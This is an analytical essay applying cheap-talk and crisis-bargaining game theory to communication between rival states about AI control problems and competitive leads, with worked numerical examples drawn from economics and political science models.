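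Arbitration does much better than mediation when the bias is small. At b = 0.05, it removes 85% of the loss that the best mediation leaves. It only requires a listener that can't back out, but a state usually can.

### When the listener doesn't know the speaker's motive

Governments seldom know each other's bias. Blume and colleagues summarize a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. In this model, a speaker whose interests match the listener's can reveal low levels of danger exactly.

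A worked example in the uniform-quadratic model shows why. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be candid, with no bias, or alarmist, wanting as large a slowdown as possible whatever the danger. A candid speaker reports any danger below 0.59 exactly. The listener believes the report and slows by that amount, because an alarmist would never send such a mild message. A candid speaker says "grave" if the danger is higher, and an alarmist always says it. The average danger when the speaker says "grave" is 0.59, so the listener slows by 0.59. A candid speaker that has found a danger of 0.9 would like a larger slowdown but cannot distinguish itself from an alarmist.

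The alarmist only needs a bias of 0.59 or more for the same equilibrium to exist. If the listener knew of such a bias, neither direct talk nor a mediator could convey anything. So when rivals suspect each other of wanting to win a race, reassurance about a danger may be more believable than alarm.

Doubt about motives can also help a moderately biased speaker communicate. A speaker with a known bias of 0.3 conveys nothing in a single statement. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the bias is zero, two distinct messages can work, leading to slowdowns of 0.16 and 0.60. The unbiased speaker sends the stronger message for dangers above 0.38, and the biased speaker sends it for dangers above 0.08. The listener's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.069 when it faces the biased speaker, but rises from 0, under full honesty, to 0.029 when it faces the unbiased speaker. On average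 the listener would still do better to know the motive (0.042 against 0.049), so learning about a rival's motives is worthwhile in this example, even though the listener may learn that it should ignore what the rival says.

### When lying costs a little

A government caught lying may face consequences, and faking test results takes work. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such costs to Crawford and Sobel's model. In his version, each claim has a literal meaning, such as "the danger is 0.4", and the cost of a claim grows with its distance from the truth.

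Almost every speaker then exaggerates. The listener discounts for this, so a speaker that told the truth would seem to have found less danger than it did. If the cost is k times the square of the exaggeration, the exaggeration grows towards b/k as the danger rises. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, claims end up about 0.05 too high, and the listener can infer the true danger over most of the scale. With k = 0.1, the exaggeration grows towards 0.5, and claims reach the top of the scale by the time the danger is about 0.57, so all greater dangers get the same maximal claim.

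This is Kartik's general result. Speakers with low θ reveal it, while those with high θ pool on the strongest claims. If the scale has a top, no lying cost is large enough to separate everyone. Higher lying costs still bring the outcome closer to the truth, even at biases where costless talk would convey nothing. For AI powers, this is an argument for anything that makes a false claim more likely to be caught later, even if nobody can check the claim when a government makes it.

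*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2004) models a speaker who files a formal report, which is slightly costly to falsify, and can add a free informal remark. If the cost is small enough, there are equilibria in which every speaker files the most extreme report and the informal remarks carry all the information. Identical official declarations from every government would therefore be poor evidence that their diplomats had told each other nothing.

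### Free labels and private numbers

Many proposals for AI talks involve agreed incident categories, perhaps with severity scores. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models a speaker that sends both a label, which carries no penalty, and a number, which carries a penalty if it departs from a private standard. The standard might be a state's own scoring system, whose results the listener never sees. The speaker chooses the label before it knows its score.

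When the bias is small, both sides do worse with the label and the number together than with the label alone. The labels are already narrow, so the number adds little detail. But it makes the higher label more attractive to a speaker on the boundary, so the labels have to widen to keep that speaker honest. The harm from widening them slightly exceeds the benefit of the number. In Bertomeu's numerical example, the net harm is only about a hundredth of the listener's total loss. At a moderate bias the labels are wide and the number adds more, and in another of his examples both sides do better with the pair than with either one alone. A number without a label does worst when interests are close, because the errors in the private standard remain even if the two sides agree completely.

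Bertomeu also finds that a number alone can become almost fully revealing as the cost of departing from the standard shrinks towards zero. The apparent conflict with Kartik's result arises because Bertomeu's scale has no top, so speakers inflate their numbers without limit and the errors in their standards become small by comparison. The result needs an extra assumption about how the listener's responses behave as the cost shrinks. The speaker also loses a lot by inflating. In the uniform-quadratic case with b = 0.05, its expected cost of inflation approaches 0.05, whereas its total expected loss with three free messages is 0.018.

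An agreed definition can't remove the bias. Suppose two governments with b = 0.05 write a glossary that divides the scale into equal thirds. A speaker that has found 0.30 should say "slight", which gets a slowdown of 0.17. But it wants a slowdown of 0.35, and "serious" gets 0.50, which is closer, so it will say "serious". The boundary between the two words will then move down until a speaker at the boundary has no reason to prefer either one.

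Definitions can still help by making private standards more alike. In the version of Bertomeu's model where dangers are normally distributed and the speaker reports only a number, the listener always learns more when the standards contain less noise. It learns less when the speaker is held more strictly to its own standard, because the report then reproduces that standard's errors. The listener would therefore gain more from a common test for deceptive behaviour in AI systems than from a rule that each state must report faithfully on its own test. A speaker with a small bias would also prefer the common test, but one with a large enough bias would prefer noisy standards, because the listener then reacts less to its numbers and it loses less by inflating them.

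## Two issues: agreeing on control while competing for the lead

So far the speaker has known only one thing the listener wants to learn. An AI power would like to know at least two things about its rival: how hard its systems are to control, and how far ahead it is in chips and models. Suppose the two sides' interests are close on control, because an accident would hurt both, but clash on the lead.

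Each fact lies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the worst control problem or the greatest lead. We assume for now that the two are independent and that every level is equally likely. The listener chooses its own slowdown to match the speaker's control problem, and its concessions in bargaining over technology to match the speaker's lead. The speaker's bias is 0.05 on control and 0.35 on the lead, where it would like the listener to treat it as much further ahead than it is. Each side's losses are squared, as before, and added across the two issues.

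If the states talk only about control, the one-issue model applies unchanged. The speaker's three messages cut the listener's expected loss on control from 0.083 to 0.016. Whatever the listener hears about control, it still expects a lead of 0.5, so the speaker can't gain on the lead by lying about control. Nothing the speaker says about the lead alone is credible, since 0.35 is above the limit of 1/4. So a bitter dispute over one issue doesn't have to prevent credible talk about another, provided the facts are unrelated.

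### Two speakers with different stakes

The listener can learn far more with a second speaker. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that two speakers can generally reveal everything about two issues, however large their conflicts with the listener. The result depends on the direction of each speaker's bias.

The two issues can be plotted on a graph, with the error in the listener's slowdown on the horizontal axis and the error in its concessions on the vertical axis. The listener's ideal is the origin, where both errors are zero. Suppose a rival government has no bias on control but wants larger concessions than the listener does, so its ideal lies directly above the origin. A safety institute that knows the same facts wants more slowdown than the listener does but has no stake in the race, so its ideal lies directly to the right.

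The listener now relies on what the government says about control and what the institute says about the lead. If the government lied about control, it would move the outcome sideways from the crossing point, and so further from its own ideal, which is directly above that point. It therefore tells the truth. The institute does too, because its ideal is directly to one side of the crossing point, and lying about the lead would move the outcome up or down. Each speaker would like to lie about the other issue, but the listener doesn't ask it about that issue.

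Battaglini (1999), a working version of the paper, shows that with squared losses the biases needn't be at right angles, as long as the two ideals don't lie on one line through the listener's. The listener asks each speaker about the mixture of issues on which the other is biased. For the government with biases of 0.05 on control and 0.35 on the lead, a ratio of one to seven, the institute reports the control problem plus seven times the lead, and the government reports the control problem alone. If the government exaggerates the control problem by 0.07, the listener has to lower its estimate of the lead by 0.01 to fit the institute's figure. For a small exaggeration, the government's gain on control exactly cancels its loss on the lead, and a larger one leaves it worse off.

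Two speakers can sometimes reveal everything even about a single issue, but that depends on how the listener interprets reports that contradict each other. Battaglini found that such arrangements break down if the speakers occasionally make mistakes, at least when their biases are large. With two issues, the speakers answer different questions, so their reports can't contradict each other. The two-issue equilibrium also holds if the speakers can talk beforehand, because with squared losses they have no other pair of reports that both would stick to. But it requires an unbounded scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a government's report of 0.9 and an institute's total of 0.5 would imply a negative lead, which is outside the scale.

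This construction, which Lai, Lim and Wang tested in the laboratory, is demanding for the listener, who should consult each party about the issue on which that party has nothing to gain. In Battaglini's own opening example, by contrast, each side chose the subject it cared about. When the House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules talked about health, and their opponents talked almost exclusively about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry.

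A single rival state doesn't meet the condition. As Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out, each of Battaglini's speakers is credible only because the other is there. If a government reports on both issues itself, it can move the outcome in any direction, including straight towards its own ideal. Having a national institute report on the second issue doesn't help if the government approves what the institute publishes, because there is still only one speaker. Two companies from the same country might be independent, but if both mainly want the rival to think their country is ahead, their biases lie on nearly the same line.

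A second speaker also has to know about the right issue. In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk and Delegation*, Kim and Rothenberg model lobbyists who each have their own field of expertise. They find that full revelation is possible only if each lobby agrees completely with the legislator about its own field. A safety institute that knows only about control and always wants more caution can't inform the listener about the lead.

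### Ranking as a way to be believed

A second issue can still help a single speaker be believed if stressing one issue means playing down the other. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) starts from the observation that a professor who praises every student convinces nobody, but may be believed when she says which of two students is better.

Suppose the speaker now has a bias of 0.5 on both issues, too large for it to say anything credible about either one alone. It says only whether its control problem or its lead is greater. If the two are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the listener responds with 2/3 on the issue named as greater and 1/3 on the other.

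Suppose the control problem is 0.6 and the lead 0.3, and the speaker wants responses of 1.1 and 0.8. If it truthfully says that control is greater, it gets 0.67 and 0.33, for a loss of 0.43² + 0.47², or about 0.41. If it claims that the lead is greater, it gets 0.33 and 0.67, for a loss of 0.77² + 0.13², or about 0.61. Lying therefore raises its loss by about 0.2, which is two thirds of the gap between the true values. The speaker's bias doesn't affect this difference, because it wants the same amount more on both issues and can only shift emphasis from one to the other. Since squaring makes large shortfalls count most, the speaker does best to emphasize the issue that really is greater.

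The ranking cuts the listener's expected loss on each issue by a third, to 0.056, and would do so at any bias that was the same on both. The gain grows with the number of issues. The expected loss per issue is 1/(6(N + 1)) for N independent issues of this kind, so a full ranking of nine AI risks would inform the listener about as well as the three-message equilibrium does at a bias of 0.05. But a ranking does not reveal a level common to all the issues. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst whose ranking of shares reveals how they compare with each other, but not where the whole market is going. A government could likewise rank nine risks honestly without revealing to its rival whether all nine are grave or all nine are trivial.

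Control and the lead are unlikely to matter equally to a state, and ranking them is informative only if the difference is not too large. If both biases are 0.5, there is an informative equilibrium as long as the speaker cares less than three times as much about one issue as about the other. If both are 1, the ratio has to be below 5/3. Unequal biases need not prevent informative ranking, because the listener can discount the favoured issue.

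One of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples fits two AI powers rather well if its two abstract issues are taken to be control and the lead. The speaker's bias is 1 on the lead and 1/4 on control, which is just enough to rule out credible statements if control were the only issue. In equilibrium, the speaker warns of serious control problems whenever the true problem exceeds 0.16 plus 0.11 times its lead. A more advanced speaker therefore needs a slightly worse problem before it will warn, so the listener estimates the lead at 0.49 after a warning and 0.54 without one. The speaker is so eager to look advanced that even this small difference deters it from false alarms. The listener's expected loss on control is half what it would be without talk.

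*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) goes further and considers a speaker whose wishes don't depend on the facts. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to overestimate both its control problem and its lead, and cares four times as much about the lead. The possible situations form a square, with the size of the lead running across and the severity of the control problem running up. A line through the middle divides the square, and the speaker says which side the truth is on. If the speaker prefers one of the two messages, rotating the line half a turn swaps the sides and makes it prefer the other. At some angle in between, it is indifferent and has no reason to lie. In this case, one message leads to estimates of 0.74 for control and 0.44 for the lead, and the other to 0.26 and 0.56. Both are worth 2.5 to the speaker (0.74 + 4 × 0.44 and 0.26 + 4 × 0.56).

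| Speaker | Estimates of control and lead after one message | After the other | Listener's expected loss on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.50, 0.50 | – | 0.083 |
| Bias of 0.5 on both issues | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.056 |
| Bias of 1/4 on control, 1 on the lead | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.11, 0.54 | 0.042 |
| Wants both estimates high, the lead four times as much | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.26, 0.56 | 0.026 |

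The argument works for any continuous preferences of this kind and any prior beliefs. Lipnowski and Ravid credit it with showing that a speaker can inform a listener even when the speaker's motives are known and fixed. A state that only wants its rival to pause has no second-best outcome to recommend, but a second issue can give it one. Trager also models crises in which a second issue is in dispute.

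One reason for caution is that the speaker in the last row gets 2.5 from either message but would also get 2.5 by keeping quiet, so it has no particular reason to talk. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a speaker strictly gains only if it prefers one high estimate and one low estimate to two middling ones. A second reason is that the listener has to know how the speaker weighs the issues. It can tolerate some doubt if there are more issues than possible kinds of speaker, so a listener who thinks the rival could be either of two kinds would need a third issue.

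Where the two states' interests on an issue are close, ranking it against another issue is also less informative than direct statements about it. With the original biases of 0.05 and 0.35, comparing control with the lead would reduce the listener's loss on control only to about 0.074, whereas three messages about control alone reduce it to 0.016.

### When a warning doubles as a boast

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the listener learns nothing about the lead from the control problem. For AI, this is hard to believe. A model can evade its operators' restrictions only if it is capable enough, so a government that announces such an escape also reveals that it has a model that capable.

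Levy and Razin (2007) showed in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this kind of leakage limits communication. They analyse a speaker with lexicographic preferences, meaning it compares outcomes on one issue first and considers the other only to break a tie. Their *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (2007) extends the result to preferences like Crawford and Sobel's, which come to resemble lexicographic ones when the conflict is large.

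Roughly, if the speaker cares enormously about the lead, any two messages it uses must leave the listener with almost the same estimate of the lead. Otherwise, the speaker would always send the one that produced the higher estimate. Its choice between them then depends only on control, so it sends one message when the control problem is above some level of severity and the other when it is below. But if serious control problems tend to go with a large lead, the message sent when the problem is serious also produces a higher estimate of the lead. The speaker therefore always sends that message, and the listener learns nothing about either issue, even if the two sides agree entirely about control.

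This seems to contradict the rotating line, which works for any prior beliefs, including correlated ones. But the rotating line assumes a speaker who doesn't care about the facts. Such a speaker is indifferent between its two messages whatever it has found, so the line can run at whatever angle keeps the estimates balanced. If the speaker cares even slightly whether the listener responds correctly on control, it is no longer indifferent, and that concern fixes the angle. Levy and Razin accordingly grant in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that informative equilibria can exist at any level of conflict, but show that for large conflicts they depend on knife-edge assumptions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply, in effect, that the speaker's gain from abandoning their equilibrium shrinks to nothing as the biases grow. The dispute then comes down to whether a government would exploit a very small advantage,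 and some might, since diplomats can spend months negotiating a single adjective.

For moderate conflicts, a made-up case shows how much leakage honest talk can bear. Imagine 100 equally likely situations:

| | Far ahead | Not far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious control problem | 40 | 10 |
| Mild control problem | 10 | 40 |

If the speaker reports honestly on control, a listener that hears "serious" should think it 80% likely that the speaker is far ahead, and a listener that hears "mild" should think it 20% likely. Let k be what the speaker gains when the listener takes the right precautions, and let r be what the speaker would gain if the listener went from being certain that the speaker was not far ahead to being certain that it was. If a speaker with a mild problem says "serious", it loses k and gains 0.6r, so honesty requires k to be at least 0.6r. If the severity of the problem and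 the speaker's lead were less closely related, with 30 situations in each of the cells that now hold 40 and 20 in each of the others, the gain from lying would fall to 0.2r, and the speaker would still report honestly with r up to five times k.

The leak makes different statements unreliable depending on what the speaker wants its rival to think about the lead. A state that wants to look far ahead, perhaps to discourage competitors or impress investors, is tempted to exaggerate its control problems. Its warnings are suspect, but its reassurances are believable because they make it look less advanced. If a state would rather hide its lead, perhaps to avoid provoking a crash programme in the rival's country, r is negative and the pattern reverses. The state is tempted to keep quiet about serious problems, but the listener should take its warnings seriously, since a state with only mild problems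 would have no reason to make itself look more advanced than it is.

Before reacting to a rival's admission that its systems are escaping control, a government should ask whether the rival wants to look strong. Speakers in the same country may differ on this. A company raising money and a defence ministry concealing a project could publish the same warning, but the ministry's would be more credible.

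Promises can also reveal information about who is ahead. A state may offer a joint pause because it is far enough ahead to pause safely, or because it is so far behind that it wants to halt the race. If the listener suspects the second, a state that cares about looking strong will hesitate to make the offer, even if it sincerely wants the pause.

### Keeping the issues apart, or together

Negotiators can discuss control and competition separately, as American officials have done by keeping chip controls out of talks about AI. The models support this if the bias on control is small and a state can infer little about who is ahead from a control problem. Talk about control then works as well as it would between two states that were not competing, and discussing the lead as well would add little.

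If the bias on control is 1/4 or more, separate talks on control convey nothing, and the argument favors linking the two issues instead. Joint talks can convey something because the speaker has to give ground on the lead to press its point on control, which makes what it says more credible. This argument holds only if the listener has a fair idea how the speaker weighs the two issues, and if stressing control really does weaken the speaker's position on the lead. If a warning about control makes the speaker look more advanced, and the speaker wants to look advanced, linking the issues adds no credibility.

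Separate agendas also can't stop a listener from drawing conclusions. Delegates may agree to discuss only control, but when one describes a model that deceived its testers, the other side's analysts will revise their estimate of how good that model is. A warning can't change the estimate if public test results and chip counts have already established how advanced the speaker is. In the 100 situations above, k would then only have to be greater than zero. A state that wants its rival to believe what it says about control therefore has a reason to let outsiders measure its capabilities, although a state with a secret lead will be reluctant to.

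## Models of rival states that can arm or fight

In the models so far, one side talks and the other decides. But a state that dislikes its rival's decision can go to war over it, and a state that feels threatened can build weapons or look for allies. Political scientists study such cases with models of crisis bargaining, in which two states have a dispute and either can fight if the talks go badly. Most of these models concern threats, whereas a state that promises restraint wants to calm its rival, so not all of the results apply to AI.

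### Why rivals misrepresent themselves

In a 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when, because war is costly, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. Part of his answer was that states have private information about their resolve, meaning their willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

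Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. Whoever wins, the listener would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The speaker would lose either 10 or 40, and only the speaker knows which. War is therefore worth 40 to a resolved speaker and 10 to an unresolved one. The listener makes a single offer, and would offer 40 to the first and 10 to the second if it could tell them apart. But both would rather get 40, so both claim to be resolved, and the listener learns nothing from the claim.

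A listener that thinks the two equally likely does best by offering 10. Half the time the speaker accepts and the listener keeps 90, and half the time they fight and the listener gets 40, for an average of 65. Offering 40 would get it only 60. War therefore breaks out half the time, even though both sides would have done better with any split that gave a resolved speaker between 40 and 60.

Many scholars concluded that costless diplomacy could not affect a crisis. *Dynamic Screening*, a blog post on how states assess each other's resolve, recounts that costly signaling quickly became the dominant theory. Fearon himself was more careful, writing that "it remains unclear whether cheap talk is important in international disputes". Trager (2010) quotes this line in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, but thinks that Fearon's work as a whole suggests cheap talk has no effect.

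The example depends on bluffing being safe. An unresolved speaker that claims to be resolved gets 40 if the listener believes it and can still accept 10 if the listener doesn't. In later models, talk can be informative because bluffers have something to lose.

### Threats that provoke a response

In Fearon's setting, the target of a threat can only give in or stand firm. Trager also lets the target prepare for war, for example by arming, finding an ally or striking first. His opening case is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was costless to send and staked no reputation with the German public, but Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that the reply risked driving Russia into an alliance with France, a risk Germany would have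 avoided if it had cared little about Austria.

Such a threat is still cheap talk, since the danger to the speaker comes only from what the target does if it believes the threat.

In Trager's worked example, the speaker holds 0.6 of a disputed good, and the target can take an action that cuts this to 0.4. The target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the speaker would fight over it. If the speaker threatens war, there is a 66% chance that the target backs down and a 34% chance that it arms and attacks. A speaker that doesn't want to fight can keep quiet and settle for 0.4. If a war against an armed target is worth −0.2 to this speaker, threatening is worth 0.66 × 0.6 − 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.33. That is less than 0.4, so it keeps quiet.

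Only 46% of speakers find the threat worth making, including all those who would fight. A threat therefore raises the target's belief that the speaker would fight from 14% to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero.

Trager also varied how costly war could be for the target, and with it the chance that the target would arm and attack:

| Chance that a threatened target arms and attacks | Belief that the speaker would fight, after a threat | After silence |
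|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 13% |
| 34% | 31% | 0% |
| 31% | 26% | 0% |

The more dangerous a threat is to make, the fewer states bluff. But when the danger is high, some of the most resolved states also stay silent, because they would rather attack an unprepared target. This is why silence hardly reassures the target in the top row. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilized its air defences instead of halting construction.

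Costless statements stop being informative when the target is almost certain to arm, because no state then makes a threat, and when the target is very likely to back down, because every state then makes one.

Trager reports that talk reduced the probability of war in his simulations from 14% to as little as 4%. The worked example doesn't seem to support this. Speakers threaten 46% of the time and targets fight in response to 34% of those threats, so the probability of war is about 16%. The example is better evidence that threats convey information than that they prevent war.

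### Talk that selects a settlement

Talk has a different role in Kristopher Ramsay's *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (2011). After talking, each state can fight at once or bargain. Bargaining can end in more than one way, so talk can influence which outcome the states expect, and therefore whether they bargain at all.

An invented example shows how this can also reveal information. Suppose two states can split a good worth 100 60–40 in either side's favour, and each split is stable once both sides expect it. War is worth 50 to a strong speaker and nothing to a weak one. Four in ten listeners are strong. War is worth 45 to them, so they would rather fight than accept 40. If the speaker asks for 60, strong listeners fight and the others agree. If it asks for 40, every listener agrees.

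A weak speaker gets 40 by asking for 40, but only 0.6 × 60 = 36 on average by asking for 60. A strong speaker expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 from asking for 60, which is better than fighting at once. Each speaker's demand therefore reveals its strength. If half of all speakers are strong, war breaks out 20% of the time. Without talk, war would break out 40% of the time if both sides always expected the split that favours the speaker, because strong listeners would fight. If both sides always expected the other split, strong speakers would fight, and war would break out 50% of the time.

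In this example, the message coordinates the two sides, reveals information and changes the probability of war, which are the three effects Ramsay claims for diplomacy. It works because the bargaining has several possible outcomes and a weak speaker fears being refused.

Better information can also make war more likely. Michael Joseph argued in 2021 that states can communicate their intentions persuasively through cheap talk, and that this can raise the risk of war. For example, a state might give up a border province if it thinks its neighbour will probably stop there, but fight if talks convince it that the neighbour plans to go further. The ambitious neighbour may still reveal its aims, because the state might instead be frightened into conceding far more than the province.

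Whether costless statements are credible also depends on what the speaker is hiding. In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, states are uncertain about which policy a rival prefers, not about how costly it would find a war. Costless statements can then be credible and bring peace. The intuition is that a state that exaggerates its resolve may get a better offer, but one that lies about which policy it wants may get the wrong policy.

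### Admitting that one issue matters less

In Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos." The two countries were still negotiating over Laos, but Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. In *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (2011), Trager models how giving ground on one issue can make a threat over another credible. His 2010 draft, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, includes a numerical example.

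Each side gets 50 from peace if both issues go its way, and 20 from war. The speaker loses 35 for each important issue that goes against it and 5 for each unimportant one. The target loses 15 for each issue important to it that goes against it and 5 for each unimportant one. Each issue has an independent 60% chance of being important to each side, and only that side knows whether it is. The speaker makes a costless statement, the target decides what to concede, and the speaker then decides whether to fight.

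A speaker prefers war if it loses an important issue, because it then gets at most 15 from peace, but not if it loses two unimportant issues, because it still gets 40. The chance that both issues are important to the speaker is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that neither is important is 16%.

In one equilibrium, a speaker with exactly one important issue says which one it is, and the target concedes that issue and keeps the other. A speaker with two important issues, or with none, says "both matter". Hearing this should therefore raise the target's estimate of the chance that the speaker would fight over both from 36% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

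Conceding one issue is now pointless, because a speaker that means what it says will fight anyway and a bluffer won't fight even if it gets nothing. If the target concedes nothing, it gets 20 from the 69% of speakers that would fight and 50 from the rest, or about 29 on average. Conceding both issues leaves it with 40 if neither is important to it, 30 if one is, and 20 if both are. So it concedes both unless both are important to it, and it therefore concedes both 64% of the time.

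The speaker's expected payoffs show who lies and who doesn't:

| Issues important to the speaker | Says "only the first matters" | Says "both matter" |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both | 20 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 45 | 46.4 |

A speaker that cares mainly about the first issue would like to win the second as well. But claiming that both matter would replace a certain concession on the first with a 64% chance of getting both and a 36% chance of having to fight. The second issue is worth only 5 to the speaker, too little to justify that risk, so it admits that the second matters less. Because the admission gives up the second issue, the target can believe that the speaker is serious about the first. A speaker that would fight over both would not make this admission, because it would lose the second issue.

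In this model, as in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's rankings, the speaker gives up emphasis on one issue to gain it on another, but the speaker must also decide later whether to go to war. Speakers with two important issues gain credibility too, even though bluffers imitate them, because speakers with only one important issue make a different statement.

The prediction that 64% of targets concede both issues depends on a narrow margin. A target with one important issue gets 30 from conceding both and about 29 from conceding nothing. If it thought the chance that the speaker would fight was below two thirds, instead of 69%, it would refuse, and only 16% of targets would concede both. The prediction that the speaker admits which issue matters less to it is more robust, because the speaker gets 45 from telling the truth and 39.2 from lying, and it would get even less from lying if more targets refused.

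Talk also reduces the risk of war in this example. With talk, war breaks out only if both issues are important to both sides, which happens 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36). Without talk, the risk is about 50% if targets with one important issue concede only the other, as Trager assumes. These targets would do equally well if they conceded both, which would lower the risk to about 22%.

The four kinds of speaker can never all reveal themselves, because the target would concede nothing to a speaker that admitted having no important issues. But when both sides are likely enough to stand firm on both issues, a speaker can sometimes leave the target certain that it would fight over both. Bluffing is then so unlikely to work that speakers with one important issue, or none, make a smaller demand. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) applies similar reasoning to how much a state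 demands. In that model an unresolved state never has to fight, but it may hesitate to demand a full concession because it could get less than a compromise would have given it.

All this can fail if the target takes any offer to compromise as a sign of weakness. Speakers that expect this never offer a compromise, so, as Trager points out, a negotiator's experience can't correct the target's mistaken belief. The numbers also depend on the two issues being unrelated. If giving way on one suggests that a state will give way on the other, the admission weakens the threat, much as, in Levy and Razin's analysis, a warning about control can reveal information about the lead.

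### When small doubts block cooperation

Trager's target knows what a war would mean for it, but two states deciding whether to hold back may be less sure which game they are playing. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that each choose whether to cooperate. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if attacking has the advantage over defending, and in a stag hunt if defending has the advantage. Either both countries observe which situation holds with a small error, or one of them observes it exactly.

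In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, with "stag" again standing for restraint in AI, each state gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. A state should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will, because at that probability holding back and racing have the same expected payoff (9 × 0.875 = 8 × 0.875 + 7 × 0.125).

Suppose a number describes how strongly the facts favour restraint. At zero or below, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. One government observes the number exactly, and the other observes it with an error of up to 1 point in either direction. Each then thinks the other's reading could be anywhere within 1 point of its own.

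A government with a reading of −1 or less knows that racing is the better choice, so it races. A government also races unless it is at least 87.5% sure that the other's reading is above −1, which requires a reading of at least −0.25. Because the other government reasons in the same way, each must then be 87.5% sure that the other's reading is above −0.25, which requires a reading of at least 0.5. Repeating the argument raises the required reading to 1.25, then to 2, and so on without limit.

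No reading is high enough for a government to choose restraint. A government with a reading of 10 is certain that joint restraint is better for both states, and certain that its rival is certain of this, but it still races. A smaller error shortens each step but doesn't end the sequence. Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' deep doubts about how their rivals see them, rather than taking it literally.

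Talking does not easily solve this problem, because a state that plans to race still wants its rival to hold back. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk achieves nothing when only one side can speak, with any finite number of messages. In a variant where readings are whole numbers that may be one too high, no form of talk helps. When each side can send one of two messages, talk also fails if a state that races alone does almost as well as it would if both held back. With the payoffs above, their proof applies once the lone racer gets slightly more than 8.

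They could not prove that talk always fails, and left open whether richer exchanges would work. Their result also depends on how frightened the two sides are. Suppose fear of an accident lowers each payoff from racing by 5, so that two racers get 2 each and a lone racer gets 3. A government then needs to be only 25% sure that its rival will hold back before doing the same. The requirement no longer rises at each step, and joint restraint becomes possible even without talk. Shared fear can therefore make restraint less risky, whether or not it makes either side's statements more believable.

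Public evidence could also help. The argument starts from readings at which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If both governments knew that this could never be the case, and each knew that the other knew it, the argument could not start. A major accident that both had seen might create this shared knowledge better than private assurances would.

In some models of arms races, talk can make an arms race less likely. Acharya and Ramsay contrast their results with one of these, a 2004 model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which two states decide whether to arm and each knows only its own cost of arming. Every state would like its rival not to arm, which gives it a reason to send a peaceful message whatever its costs, but states with different costs weigh the risks differently, so their messages can still convey information. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the states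 are uncertain about a fact that affects both of them rather than about each other's costs. AI powers face both kinds of uncertainty, because each has its own priorities and both are trying to work out how dangerous advanced AI is and how much a lead is worth.

Fey and Ramsay find in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that uncertainty about the other side's costs of war may be fairly harmless to peace negotiations, but uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. If the same holds for AI, hidden capabilities are a greater obstacle to agreement than hidden priorities.

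### From threats to promises of restraint

Fearon's problem is that an unresolved state in a crisis wants to look resolved. The same problem applies to promises of restraint, because a reckless state in an AI race may want to look cautious.

Trager's explanation of why threats are informative applies less easily to promises of restraint. A believed threat may lead the target to arm, which hurts a bluffer, but a believed promise of restraint leads the rival to relax, which is what a state planning to race would want. Trager notes that the temptation to catch an opponent unprepared can make peaceful intentions harder to signal credibly. So "we will match any system you build" may be more informative than "we will hold back", even though both are costless. A promise gains some credibility if the listener's response could hurt an insincere speaker, for instance if the rival concludes that the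 speaker is falling behind and presses its advantage.

The two-issue model applies better, at least when a promise openly leaves something out. Suppose a state offers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons but refuses to limit the size of its AI models. The refusal is a reason to take the nuclear promise seriously only if the state gives something up by refusing, such as a chance to win limits on its rival's models in return. A promise of restraint on everything is more like the statement that both issues matter, since sincere and insincere states can both make it.

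Fewer models deal directly with reassurance, and according to *Can rising powers reassure?* (2025), rigorous evidence on whether it works is scarce. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) find that reassuring messages can prevent unnecessary wars but can also entrench a stalemate once violence has begun. The messages in their model are costly, however, so the result provides little evidence about costless statements.

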